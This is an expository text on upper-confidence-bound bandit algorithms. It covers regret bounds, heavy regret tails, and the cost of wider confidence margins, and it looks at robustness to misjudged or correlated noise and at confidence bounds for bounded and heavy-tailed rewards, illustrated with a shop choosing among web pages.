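**Asymptotically optimal UCB.** The UCB1 proof requires the best arm's score to stay above μ₁. Lattimore and Szepesvári require only that it stay above μ₁ − ε for a small ε, so the narrower width is enough. The regret then attains the Lai–Robbins limit for normal rewards. They warn that the terms this asymptotic result ignores can dominate at every practical horizon.

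Ren and Zhang made these terms explicit for normal rewards and a nearly identical width, σ√(2 ln(n − K)/s). The regret after each arm's first play is at most Σᵢ σ²(2 ln(n − K) + 3)/Δᵢ when n − K is at least 200. If we treat the shop's clicks as normal with σ = 1/2, the total regret over 10,000 visitors is at most 483, while the bound for UCB1 is 6,635.

A better multiplier than √(2 ln n) is the number b that minimises b² + 4n·E[max(0, Z − b)²], where Z is a standard normal variable and n again excludes the first K plays. The first term comes from exploration and the second from underestimates of the best arm, so this is a more exact form of the two-outcome calculation. For n = 10,000, the best b is about 3.4, while √(2 ln n) is about 4.3.

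In 1987 Tze Leung Lai replaced ln n with a function of n/s, so the margin shrinks faster as an arm is played more. For general one-parameter families, Lai's score is the largest parameter value whose divergence from the arm's estimate is at most g(n/s)/s, where g grows like the logarithm. Lai proved that the rule attains the Lai–Robbins limit and approximates the best Bayesian policy under mild conditions.

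For normal rewards, Ren and Zhang bound the regret from each worse arm by about (2σ²/Δ)·ln(nΔ²/σ²). This has the same form as the exploration cost at the best δ in the two-outcome calculation, even though the learner does not know the gap. Their bound also includes a correction that vanishes as nΔ²/σ² grows and is at most 14.8σ²/Δ, or 37 clicks per worse page for the shop. The rule requires the horizon as an input, although a version with t/s does not. The rule's known worst-case bound is √(ln K) times the minimum.

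**MOSS**, short for "minimax optimal strategy in the stochastic case", divides n/s by the number of arms and sets the logarithm to zero when the ratio falls below 1. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that its regret is at most 39√(Kn) + ΣΔᵢ for σ = 1, which is of the best possible order. The constant is so large that the bound exceeds 12,000 for ten arms and 10,000 rounds, although regret can't exceed 10,000 if the gaps are at most 1.

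MOSS can do far worse than UCB when only a few of many arms are close to the best. Lattimore's example has K arms and a horizon of n = K³. The second-best arm has a gap of 1/K, and the others have a gap of 1. To tell the top two arms apart, the learner must play each of them about K² times. But after s = K² plays of an arm, n/(Ks) equals 1 and the width is zero. MOSS then becomes greedy while the order of the top two is still uncertain, and a mistake adds about n/K = K² to the regret. UCB has regret of order K ln K on this problem. With 1,000 arms, K² is a million and K ln K is about 7,000. Lattimore reports that the failure became extreme in experiments only at about 1,000 arms, so it is not a concern with ten pages.

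**AdaUCB.** To repair this, Lattimore replaces Ks with

H = Σⱼ min(s, √(s·sⱼ)),

where sⱼ is the number of plays of arm j. An arm with far fewer plays than the arm in question adds little to H, so H/s roughly counts the serious competitors. In the example above it is about 2 instead of K, and the width stays large enough. AdaUCB attains the Lai–Robbins limit for normal rewards, has worst-case regret of order √(Kn), and is never worse than UCB by more than a constant factor. When Lattimore published it, no other rule combined the last two properties.

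The proof assumes normal rewards with a known variance, uses a slightly inflated logarithm, and leaves the constants unspecified. Each arm's score also depends on how often the learner has played all the other arms. Lattimore left open whether a rule that scores each arm from its own data can have all three properties.

### An exact description of the regret

Upper bounds can exaggerate the cost of a wide margin, as the table of UCB1's bounds showed. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead calculate the regret itself for normal rewards and widths of the form σγ/√s, where γ may depend on the horizon. Their method is the one behind the earlier estimates of UCB1's plays, with every average at its true mean and all scores equal. If arm i then has nᵢ plays at the end, these numbers satisfy

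1/√nᵢ = 1/√n₁ + Δᵢ/(σγ), with n₁ + … + n_K = n.

Han and colleagues proved that for γ = √(2 ln n), the ratio of expected regret to Σ Δᵢnᵢ tends to 1 if K/n and the ratios Δᵢ/(σγ) tend to zero. In simulations with two arms, a horizon of 3,000 and gaps from 0.01 to 0.25, the average regret over 1,000 runs closely matched the prediction.

The Lai–Robbins formula agrees with this calculation only if all the positive gaps are large compared with σ√(K ln n/n). For the ten pages, with σ = 1/2, that quantity is 0.048 at 10,000 visitors, about half the gap. The calculation with γ = √(2 ln n) gives a regret of 265, while the formula gives 414. At a million visitors the two are closer, at 590 and 622. For small gaps the formula can overstate the regret by any factor, because it grows like 1/Δ even when there are too few rounds to lose that much reward.

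This description of expected regret holds only if γ is close to √(2 ln n) or larger. The error term contains n·exp(−γ²/2)/γ², which is 0.05 for γ = √(2 ln n) and n = 10,000 but rises to 11 if γ² is halved. At much smaller γ, the typical run still follows the calculation, but rare bad runs dominate the expectation. Han and colleagues also proved that with γ = √(2 ln n) the worst-case regret is at least about σ√(Kn ln n/8) for long horizons, so the extra factor √(ln n) in the table comes from the rule itself and not from a weakness in the proof.

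### When several arms are equally good

If two pages have the same click rate, showing either one causes no regret, but the width still affects how the shop divides visitors between them. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, proved that MOSS, AdaUCB and several related rules divide the plays unpredictably when the arms are equal. Once each arm has had a fixed share of the n plays, the logarithm in these rules' widths is roughly constant. The widths are then about as large as the random differences between the averages, so one arm can fall behind in plays for the rest of the run. UCB1's width exceeds these differences by a growing factor, so UCB1 evens out the plays.

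*Bandit Allocational Instability* (Chen and Lu, 2026) proves that every rule faces a version of this trade-off. Let R be the worst-case regret and S the largest standard deviation of any arm's number of plays, also in the worst case. If R grows more slowly than n, and the rule treats identical arms alike and plays each at least once in expectation, then R·S is at least of order n^(3/2). A rule with regret of order √n must therefore have S of order n, the largest possible. This is because a slightly worse arm's expected share of plays has to fall quickly from one half as its gap grows, although the data barely distinguish a small gap from none. The paper also shows that a UCB rule with an adjustable width can reach any point on this trade-off, up to logarithmic factors.

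An unpredictable split of visitors matters to the seller whose page loses them by chance, and to anyone who analyses the data afterwards. In Praharaj and Khamaru's simulations of two identical arms and 10,000 plays, ordinary confidence intervals computed after MOSS contained the true mean much less often than they should. UCB1 avoids most of this problem, but its averages still have a small downward bias. Wang and colleagues' formula gives a bias of about 12% of a standard error for ρ = 2 and 23% for ρ near 1/2, for two equally good pages with click rates near 50% and 10,000 visitors. The bias is inversely proportional to the width and long-run regret grows with the width's square, so doubling the width halves the bias but quadruples the regret from any worse pages.

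## How narrow widths produce rare, very costly runs

A UCB rule that attains the Lai–Robbins limit plays worse arms as rarely as a consistent rule can, and in return it runs a small risk of very large regret. Fan and Glynn proved that for such rules

P(R(n) > x) ≈ 1/x

for every x from a fixed power of n, however small, up to a constant times n. The sign ≈ compares logarithms. It means that ln P(R(n) > x), divided by ln x, tends to −1 as n grows, so the formula ignores constants and powers of ln n. Regret proportional to the horizon therefore has a probability of roughly 1/n. The Cauchy distribution has a tail of the same shape, so heavy that its mean does not exist. Here the horizon cuts the tail off.

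Half of the theorem follows from Markov's inequality. If the expected regret is of order ln n, the chance of a regret above x is at most of order (ln n)/x. Fan and Glynn proved the other half, that the chance cannot be much lower. They assume that the rewards come from a one-parameter exponential family, such as the normal distributions with a known variance, and that the rule attains the limit for every combination of means in that family. The proof also requires a third condition, this one on the family.

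### A few bad rewards from the best arm

The proof uses the same change of measure as the Lai–Robbins limit. Let two arms have true means μ₁ > μ₂, and let D(a, b) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between reward distributions with means a and b. In a second problem, arm 1 has a mean z below μ₂ and arm 2 is unchanged. Arm 2 is then the best arm, and a rule that attains the limit plays arm 1 only about (ln n)/D(z, μ₂) times.

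In the original problem, the same rewards from arm 1 are less probable by a factor of about exp(−D(z, μ₁)) per play. Over all its plays, the factor is

n^(−D(z, μ₁)/D(z, μ₂)).

The learner sees only rewards, so if these rewards occur in the original problem, it neglects arm 1 there too. Arm 1 is the best arm in that problem, so the run is a misidentification. The probability of misidentification is therefore at least about this large for every z below μ₂, and the z that brings the ratio of divergences closest to 1 gives the best bound.

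For normal rewards the ratio is ((μ₁ − z)/(μ₂ − z))², which approaches 1 as z falls towards minus infinity. The third condition is that the ratio can get arbitrarily close to 1 for every pair of means in the family. Fan and Glynn call such a family "discrimination equivalent". Continuous families generally satisfy this condition unless their lower tails are as heavy as an exponential distribution's. When the condition holds, the result applies to every problem in the family, easy or hard.

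The lower z is, the fewer plays it takes for the algorithm to neglect arm 1, so a high-regret run most likely begins with a few very low rewards from that arm. Suppose the rewards are normal with σ = 1/2, the true means are 0.55 for arm 1 and 0.45 for arm 2, and the width is σ√(2 ln t/s). If arm 1's first reward is below −1.70, its score stays under 0.45 until round 10,000. This event alone has a probability of about 3.5 in a million.

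A worse arm is exponentially unlikely to win by looking too good. The learner would keep playing it and collecting evidence against it, so the arm would need a number of unusually high rewards proportional to n. Fan and Glynn proved that even in runs where a worse arm gets far more plays than usual, its empirical mean is almost certainly close to its true mean. Someone who inspects such a run afterwards would therefore see normal rewards from the arm the learner settled on, and would find the misleading data in the few plays of the arm it gave up.

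With more than two arms, an algorithm settles on the third-best arm only if it underestimates both better arms, which has a probability of order 1/n². The second-best arm therefore determines the tail of the regret distribution, although all the worse arms also contribute to expected regret.

### Clicks and other bounded rewards

Clicks do not satisfy the third condition, because a click rate cannot fall below zero. The ratio of divergences is smallest when the best page draws no clicks at all, where it equals ln(1 − μ₁)/ln(1 − μ₂). For click rates of 55% and 45% this is 1.34, so the tail falls like x^(−1.34). The exponent is exact for KL-UCB, which scores each arm by the largest mean whose divergence from the empirical mean is at most (ln t)/s. In the shop with two pages, the best page would have to draw no clicks from its first 16 visitors to be passed over until round 10,000, which happens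 about 3 times in a million.

This protection nearly vanishes at realistic click rates, such as 2.1% and 2%, where the exponent is −1.05. For any family, the exponent approaches −1 as the two best means get closer together.

*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends these results beyond one-parameter families. It covers a version of KL-UCB that needs to know only, for example, that rewards lie in a given interval. The probability that this algorithm plays the second-best arm more than x times is at most of order 1/x, again on a logarithmic scale. If the rewards can take only finitely many known values, the paper gives the exact exponent of this decay. For general rewards on an interval, the probability may fall faster than 1/x, and the best upper and lower bounds do not yet match.

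### Typical runs and the second moment

Most runs show no sign of this tail. Fan and Glynn cite their earlier results for problems with two or more arms and normal rewards with standard deviation 1. In these problems, R(n)/ln n converges to Σ 2/Δᵢ with probability 1. The regret is also approximately normally distributed, centred at (Σ 2/Δᵢ)·ln n with variance (Σ 8/Δᵢ²)·ln n. Both sums are over the worse arms.

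After rescaling to σ = 1/2, the typical regret with one worse arm and a gap of 0.1 is 69 over a million rounds, with a standard deviation of 26. Under the normal approximation, a regret of 50,000 is nearly 2,000 standard deviations away, but the tail theorem implies that it occurs in very roughly one run in a million. The two results are consistent because the normal approximation describes most runs, while the theorem describes the few in which the learner gives up on the best arm.

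Those few runs hardly affect the expected regret. A loss of 100,000 with probability one in a million adds only 0.1 to it. But the same loss adds 10,000 to the second moment, while the variance of typical runs is about 690. When the three conditions hold, the expected value of R(n)ᵖ for p > 1 grows roughly at least as fast as n^(p−1). Choosing a rule with the lowest possible mean regret therefore does almost nothing to keep the variance small.

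### What a lighter tail costs

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to multiply ln t in the score by 1 + b, for some b > 0. With normal rewards, this widens every margin by a factor of √(1 + b). The best arm's estimated reward must now be lower for the learner to keep neglecting it, so the tail exponent falls from −1 to −(1 + b). But in the long run the learner also plays each worse arm 1 + b times as often. For any rule whose chance of linear regret falls at least as fast as n^(−(1+b)) on every problem in a class, the expected number of plays of each worse arm must eventually be at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins minimum for that class.

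The table shows this for two arms with means 0.55 and 0.45 and a horizon of 10,000. The second row is the probability that the best arm's score is below 0.45 at the end, summed over all numbers of plays. The last row uses the calculation by Han and colleagues that sets all scores equal.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a linear-regret run, n^(−(1+b)) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
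| Upper bound from summing normal tails, σ = 1/2 | 16 in a million | 6 in 10 billion |
| Clicks under KL-UCB, n^(−1.34(1+b)) | 5 in a million | 2 in 100 billion |
| Expected regret, normal rewards | 31 | 54 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 6 for b = 0 and about 17 for b = 1, which shows roughly how much the logarithmic scale leaves out. Doubling the exploration loses about 23 clicks in nearly every run, while the risk it removes adds at most 0.1 clicks to the expected regret. As in the two-outcome calculation, a shop that cares only about average clicks should not double the exploration.

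UCB1 already has a wide margin. For rewards between 0 and 1, its width corresponds to b = 3, so by Fan and Glynn's result its tail exponent is −4 or lower. Its long-run regret is four times that of the asymptotically optimal rule, but the wider margin makes runs with very large regret rarer.

Fan and Glynn checked the exponents by simulation. With normal rewards of standard deviation 1, means of 0.1 and 0, and a horizon of 7,000, they plotted ln P(N₂(n) > x)/ln x for x from 5% to 95% of the horizon. The curves for b = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 levelled off at about −1, −1.25, −1.5 and −1.75, as predicted. With a gap of 0.1 between the means, the learner usually plays the worse arm several hundred times, so the power law can describe only the right-hand part of each curve.

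A second experiment used KL-UCB on two arms, one with a success rate of 0.4 and the other with a rate of 0.475, 0.5 or 0.525, over horizons from 10,000 down to 3,400. The exponents approached −1.26, −1.36 and −1.46, again in line with the formula.

### Making large regret exponentially unlikely

With any fixed b, the chance of linear regret falls only as a power of n. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) set a stricter standard, calling a rule light-tailed if this chance is at most exp(−C·n^β) for some positive C and β, even on the hardest problem for each horizon n. They proved that no consistent rule is light-tailed. For rules with logarithmic regret on every problem, including the usual versions of UCB and Thompson sampling, the worst-case chance of linear regret falls no faster than a power of n.

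A learner can give up consistency and still keep its worst-case regret near the minimum order, √n. Simchi-Levi and colleagues do so by replacing the usual width σ√(η ln n/s) with

σ√(ηn ln n)/s,

where η is a tuning constant. The new width is √(n/s) times the old one. It is enormous for an arm with few plays, but it shrinks like 1/s instead of 1/√s.

To see why this helps, write A for σ√(ηn ln n) and let Δ be the gap between two arms. For the best arm's score to drop below the midpoint of the two true means after s plays, its rewards must fall short of their expected total by at least A + sΔ/2. By the sub-Gaussian tail bound, this has a probability of at most

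exp(−(A + sΔ/2)²/(2sσ²)).

The square of a sum is at least four times the product of its terms, so (A + sΔ/2)² ≥ 2AsΔ. The s then cancels in the exponent, which leaves a bound of exp(−AΔ/σ²) at every sample size. Since A grows like √(n ln n), the chance of abandoning the best arm is exponentially small in about √n. This holds even in the first few plays, where the standard width is again weakest. With that width, A would be σ√(ηs ln n), and for small s the bound would be only about n^(−η/2).

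For two arms, the worst-case expected regret remains of order √(n ln n), and the worst-case chance of linear regret is at most exp(−c√n) for some constant c. No rule with worst-case regret of about order √n can raise the power of n in that exponent above 1/2. For K arms, replacing n with n/K under the root gives worst-case regret of order √(Kn ln n). The chance that regret exceeds x then falls roughly like exp(−x/√(Kn)), up to constants. A single rule gives this guarantee at every failure probability at once, which resolves an open question of Lattimore and Szepesvári up to a logarithmic factor.

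The drawback is higher regret on easy problems. Once a worse arm has an accurate average, the learner keeps playing it until A/s is about the gap, so each worse arm adds roughly A to the regret, however large its gap. Suppose two pages have click rates of 55% and 45%, and η = 4, the smallest value for which Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove their direct bound on expected regret. Over 10,000 visitors, the chance that the better page's score ever falls below 0.5 is less than 10⁻⁴⁸. But the equal-scores calculation gives an expected regret of 219, compared with 31 for the asymptotically optimal width. Over a million visitors, the figures are about 3,580 and 66.

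A smaller η reduces this loss, and the tail stays exponential for any positive η, though with a worse constant. Simchi-Levi and colleagues simulated two arms with mean rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 and normal noise with σ = 1, running each rule 5,000 times for 500 rounds with η from 0.01 to 0.64. Always playing the better arm would earn 400 on average. UCB with the new width averaged 393 at η = 0.01, while UCB with the standard width did best at η = 0.64, where it averaged 390. At η = 0.01 the standard rule averaged only 350, with a cluster of runs near 100, the expected reward for playing the worse arm throughout. If those runs explain the whole shortfall, they made up about one in six.

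The comparison somewhat favors the new width, because every setting in the experiment was narrower than the theory requires. The standard rule needs η of about 2 to keep its logarithmic regret. The new rule also performed poorly when η was too large, earning 310 with four arms and η = 0.64, compared with 369 for standard UCB.

### Why knowing the horizon matters

The new width depends on the horizon n. If the learner does not know n, it can use the current round t instead, and UCB keeps both its exponential tail and its worst-case regret. Successive elimination, which permanently discards an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's, does not keep both with this change. The width is small in early rounds because t is small, so the learner may discard the best arm before the width has grown. Under UCB, the learner can return to a neglected arm because its score rises with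 t.

*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) measures how not knowing the horizon n affects the chance of large regret. Suppose a rule's expected regret on each fixed problem grows like n^β. If the horizon is known, the probability of regret above x can be as small as about exp(−n^β), even when x is only slightly above the typical regret. If the horizon is unknown, the best possible probability is of order exp(−x^β). Regret of x can build up within a number of rounds proportional to x, and by then an algorithm designed for any horizon has explored only as much as a run of that length justifies. An algorithm designed for a known, long horizon can explore more from the start. If the only requirement is a bound on worst-case regret, the best possible tail is the same whether or not the horizon is known.

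Their width for a known horizon is the smaller of two terms:

η₁(n/K)^α·√(ln n)/s and η₂√(n^β ln n/s).

The second term applies while an arm has had few plays, and it determines the tail of the regret distribution on a fixed problem. The first term applies later and keeps worst-case regret to about order n^α. The powers α and β can be chosen separately, as long as α is at least 1/2 and β is no larger than α. Lowering β towards 0 makes regret on a fixed problem grow at a nearly logarithmic rate, while the tail still decays exponentially in n^β.

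At ordinary horizons, however, a small β has much the same effect as a fixed b. With η₂ = σ√2, the second term is the normal-reward width with 1 + b = n^β. For β = 0.1, that factor is 2.5 at 10,000 rounds and 4 at a million, and UCB1 already uses a factor of 4.

Forced exploration offers another intermediate design. In Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, the learner plays the least-played arm whenever some arm has had fewer than g(t) plays. Otherwise it follows the empirical means, with or without a small data-based bonus. If g grows faster than ln t, expected regret is at most g(n)·ΣΔᵢ plus a constant, without any knowledge of the noise level. For two normal arms and a slowly growing g, the chance of linear regret is

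exp(−Δ²g(n)/(2σ²)),

up to a factor in the exponent that tends to 1. Gupta and colleagues proved that no rule with the same limit on expected regret for all such problems has a better exponent.

This tail eventually falls faster than any power of n, but how soon depends heavily on the gap. Let g(t) = (ln t)², which forces 85 plays of each arm in 10,000 rounds. With σ = 1/2, the formula gives a chance of about e⁻⁴² for a gap of 0.5, but 18% for a gap of 0.1. The latter is far worse than the 1/n of the UCB rule, which keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough for the gap. For the 0.1 gap, the forced schedule's formula drops below 1/n only when ln n exceeds 50, or after about 5 × 10²¹ rounds.

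## When the noise level is unknown or misjudged

Forced exploration is unusual because it doesn't require knowing how noisy the rewards are. A UCB width usually depends on the noise level σ. For independent clicks, σ = 1/2 is always large enough, but other rewards have no such limit. If the shop wants to maximise the amount each visitor spends, for example, it has to guess σ.

Suppose the learner assumes a noise constant of σ, but the true constant is σ₀. With the width σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/s), the tail bound guarantees only that the failure probability is at most δ^(σ²/σ₀²). If σ₀ is twice σ, a stated limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 10. Setting σ too high keeps the bound valid but increases long-run regret, which grows with σ².

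*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) uses two makeshift choices for σ², an upper bound from Hoeffding's lemma and the empirical variance. The upper bound can be far too large, and the empirical variance is generally too small because the variance of a reward is only a lower limit for σ². For a page with a click rate of 2%, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.14, the smallest valid σ is 0.35, and Hoeffding's lemma gives 0.5.

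### An assumed variance that is too small

Fan and Glynn calculated the effect on regret for two arms with normal rewards. The learner uses the asymptotically optimal width for variance σ², but the true variance is σ₀². On the logarithmic scale of the previous section, the probability of more than x plays of the worse arm is about x^(−σ²/σ₀²). If σ₀ is larger than σ, the expected number of these plays grows at least about as fast as

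n^(1 − σ²/σ₀²).

With an assumed variance of 1 and a true variance of 4, the exponent is 0.75, so the worse arm gets about 1,000 of the first 10,000 plays and 32,000 of the first million, ignoring constants. The exponent approaches 1 as σ₀ grows.

The formula comes from the same rare event as before, a few very low rewards from the best arm. The assumed variance determines how many such rewards it takes for the learner to neglect the arm, while the true variance determines how unlikely those rewards are. The earlier tail exponent of −1 is therefore multiplied by σ²/σ₀². The variances of the other arms do not affect the exponent.

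Fan and Glynn simulated two arms with means of 0.1 and 0, keeping the assumed variance at 1 while raising the true variance, σ₀², from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.5. They measured how often the worse arm got at least 80% of the plays, and the exponents levelled off at −1/σ₀², as predicted. The same result holds for Thompson sampling with a misjudged variance.

### Correlated rewards

A learner that knows the variance exactly can still have this problem if successive rewards from an arm are positively correlated. Fan and Glynn consider normal rewards in which each deviation from the mean is β times the arm's previous deviation plus fresh noise, with β between 0 and 1. The average of many such rewards has about (1 + β)/(1 − β) times the variance it would have if they were independent. The tail exponent is therefore no lower than −(1 − β)/(1 + β), and simulations suggest that this bound is exact. At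 β = 0.6 the variance of the average is about four times as large, so expected regret grows at least about as fast as n^0.75, just as when the learner underestimates the variance fourfold.

Correlation has the same effect on 0-or-1 rewards. Suppose the best arm succeeds 80% of the time in the long run and the second-best 70%. If the best arm's rewards are independent, the tail exponent of KL-UCB is −1.34. If the best arm instead succeeds 85% of the time after a success and 60% after a failure, the exponent is −0.76, and regret grows at least about as fast as n^0.24. These calculations assume that an arm's state changes only when the learner plays it, which is more realistic for a machine than for a web page.

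Hoeffding's lemma still applies to each single reward, but it no longer bounds the error of the average. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) makes the same point about arms with hidden states. Rewards between 0 and 1 can then be as noisy as rewards with a much larger σ, so the confidence margins have to be wider.

### What a wider margin protects against

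Fan and Glynn's remedy for heavy regret tails, which multiplies ln t in the score by 1 + b, also protects against a misjudged variance. With this change, a rule designed for normal rewards with variance σ² keeps logarithmic regret for all independent sub-Gaussian rewards whose variance proxy σ₀² is at most (1 + b)σ². UCB1 corresponds to b = 3 for rewards between 0 and 1, so it would therefore keep logarithmic regret for σ₀ up to 1.

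Fan and Glynn proved a similar guarantee for rewards that follow a Markov chain with finitely many states, if the correlation is not too strong for the chosen b. For the normal rewards with carry-over, they have only simulations. They set 1 + b to 1.1·(1 + β)/(1 − β), with β up to 0.45, and the tail exponent was slightly below −1.1 each time. At β = 0.45, this setting almost triples the exploration term.

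### Why the learner needs some bound on the noise

No fixed b covers every possible σ₀. In *Bandit algorithms: Letting go of logarithmic regret for statistical robustness*, Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2021) proved that if a rule is consistent on all sub-Gaussian problems, whatever their σ, the ratio of its regret to ln n tends to infinity on each of them.

The proof uses the Lai–Robbins argument. A consistent rule must play a worse arm about ln n/D times, where D is now the smallest divergence between that arm's distribution and any distribution in the class that would make it the best arm. Without a bound on σ, D is zero. If one in a million of the arm's rewards is changed to 1,000,000, its mean rises by about 1, but the divergence is only about one in a million, so a learner needs roughly a million plays to notice the change. Making the changed rewards rarer and larger can make the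 divergence as small as one likes. The altered rewards are still sub-Gaussian, but with a very large σ. The theorem also covers bounded rewards with an unknown range.

Regret can still be nearly logarithmic. Ashutosh and colleagues use the width √(f(t) ln t/s), where f grows without limit but more slowly than any power of t. For sub-Gaussian rewards, the regret is eventually at most Σᵢ (4f(n) ln n/Δᵢ + 4Δᵢ), but this can take a long time. The width matches the usual one for normal rewards once f(t) reaches 2σ². With f(t) = ln t, this happens after about 3,000 rounds for σ = 2 and 66 million for σ = 3. With f(t) = ln ln t, it takes 1,600 rounds for σ = 1 and e²⁹⁸¹ for σ = 2. Ashutosh and colleagues therefore suggest guessing σ and setting f(t) to 8σ² plus a slowly growing term. A good guess shortens the wait, and the algorithm remains consistent even if the guess is bad.

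### Inverting Chernoff's bound

For rewards between 0 and 1, the known range lets a learner adapt its widths without a guess. KL-UCB uses the fact that the variance of a click depends on the click rate. The Cramér–Chernoff method with the exact moment generating function of a 0-or-1 reward, instead of the sub-Gaussian limit, gives Chernoff's bound

P(μ̂ ≤ μ − ε) ≤ exp(−s·d(μ − ε, μ)), where d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

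The function d(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between click distributions with rates p and q. The bound gives an upper limit equal to the largest u between 0 and 1 with d(μ̂, u) ≤ ln(1/δ)/s. KL-UCB replaces ln(1/δ) with ln t or a slightly larger function, then plays the arm with the largest u. There is no closed-form formula for u, but a computer finds it quickly because d(μ̂, u) increases as u rises above μ̂.

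For example, suppose ten rewards average 3/4 and the confidence level is 90%, so ln(1/δ)/s is 0.23. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.75 + 0.34 = 1.09, which is useless because the mean cannot exceed 1. Chernoff's bound gives 0.951. The lower limits are almost the same, 0.411 and 0.416. The Chernoff interval is lopsided because rewards with a mean near 1 cannot vary much.

KL-UCB improves most on Hoeffding-based widths when click rates are low. If two pages have click rates of 2.1% and 2%, KL-UCB shows the worse one about 40,000 ln n times in the long run, compared with 500,000 ln n for the best Hoeffding-based width. For a million visitors, even 40,000 ln n is more than half a million, so the shop could not settle on the better page by then.

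Chernoff's bound also holds for other rewards between 0 and 1, because a 0-or-1 reward has the largest moment generating function of all rewards in that range with the same mean. But the width is too large for rewards that vary little. If customers rate a page on a scale from 0 to 1 and nearly all ratings are close to 0.25, this form of KL-UCB still sets the width as if the ratings were as noisy as clicks with a 25% rate.

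### Estimating the variance

Empirical Bernstein bounds use the sample variance V instead. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a fixed sample size s, the average is within

√(2V ln(3/δ)/s) + 3 ln(3/δ)/s

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the sub-Gaussian width with V in place of σ². The second protects against a sample variance that is too small. A page with a 2% click rate gets no clicks from its first 20 visitors in two thirds of cases, and the sample variance is then 0.

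UCB-V is the UCB rule with this width and ln t in place of ln(3/δ), up to tuning constants. The number of plays of a worse arm is of order (σᵢ²/Δᵢ² + 1/Δᵢ)·ln n, where σᵢ² is now that arm's variance. UCB1-Tuned allows for error in the variance inside the square root, with the width

√((ln t/s)·min(1/4, V + √(2 ln t/s))).

The cap of 1/4 makes it narrower than UCB1 but leaves it exposed to the rare, costly runs described earlier.

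The table compares three widths for δ = 0.05 and a fixed sample size. The Hoeffding and Chernoff widths cover only the upper limit, while the empirical Bernstein width covers both the upper and lower limits. The ratings have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.07.

| Data | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clicks from 100 visitors | 0.122 | 0.055 | 0.163 |
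| 200 clicks from 10,000 visitors | 0.012 | 0.0036 | 0.0052 |
| 100 ratings | 0.122 | 0.115 | 0.143 |
| 10,000 ratings | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.0032 |

With 100 observations, the second term of the empirical Bernstein width is already 0.123, so estimating the variance helps only once there are more observations. For clicks, Chernoff's bound is better at both sample sizes.

Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, credit the first such bounds to Audibert and colleagues and to Maurer and Pontil. Their own version is time-uniform. It compares each reward Xⱼ with a prediction X̂ⱼ from the earlier rewards, essentially their running average. With the recommended setting, the width after s rewards is about

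(2/s)·√(U·(ln(1/(4δ)) + ½ ln(2U))), where U = 8 + Σⱼ ψ(|Xⱼ − X̂ⱼ|) and ψ(x) = −ln(1 − x) − x.

The bound comes from a mixture of supermartingales, as the normal-mixture bound does. It applies once U is large enough. If the mean drifts, the bound covers the average of the means so far.

For small x, ψ(x) is close to x²/2, so U grows by about half the variance with each reward. For x near 1, ψ(x) is much larger, so the bound adapts less to the variance of clicks. After 10,000 rewards with δ = 0.05, the width is about 0.002 for the ratings, 0.011 for clicks at a rate of 2% and 0.021 at 50%. The normal mixture with σ = 1/2 gives 0.019 in all three cases. In the experiments of Chugg and Ramdas, the new bound was narrower than the best earlier closed-form bound after roughly 500 to 1,000 observations.

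### Heavy-tailed rewards

Chugg and Ramdas note that when rewards are unbounded, a confidence bound can hold at finite sample sizes only if the learner assumes some limit on the tails or moments in advance. This assumption can be much weaker than sub-Gaussianity, but the learner then has to replace the empirical mean with another estimator.

Suppose one visitor in 1,000 spends 1,000 and the rest spend nothing, so the true mean is 1. After 100 visitors, the average is 0 in 90% of runs and at least 10 in the others. Given only that the variance is at most v, Chebyshev's inequality gives the width √(v/(δs)). With δ = 1/n, this is √(vn/s), which stays at least √v throughout the horizon. A UCB rule with this width could not separate two arms whose gap is smaller than the standard deviation.

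Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) restore a logarithmic confidence width in *Bandits with heavy tail* by using more robust estimates. They assume that the reward X satisfies E[|X|^(1+ε)] ≤ u for a known u and a known ε between 0 and 1. The variance must be finite when ε = 1 but can be infinite when ε is smaller.

The truncated mean counts the j-th reward as 0 if its size exceeds (uj/ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)). With u = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 1/10,000, this threshold is 3.3 for the hundredth reward and 33 for the ten-thousandth. Truncation biases the estimate, but the moment bound limits how much of the mean can lie beyond the threshold. The remaining rewards are bounded, so Bernstein's inequality applies to them. Raising the threshold gradually keeps both errors small, and the resulting width is

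4u^(1/(1+ε))·(ln(1/δ)/s)^(ε/(1+ε)).

For ε = 1, this width is 4√(u ln(1/δ)/s), or 2.8 times the sub-Gaussian width with σ² = u. A drawback is that u bounds the size of the rewards rather than their distance from the mean, so adding a constant to every reward changes the learner's choices.

The median-of-means estimator avoids this. It splits the rewards into about 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of these averages. If the variance is bounded, each block's average is too high by a given amount with probability at most 1/4. The median is that much too high only if at least half the block averages are, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of blocks. For δ = 1/10,000 there are 74 blocks. The confidence width has the same form as for the truncated mean, but with a larger constant and the moment taken around the true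 mean.

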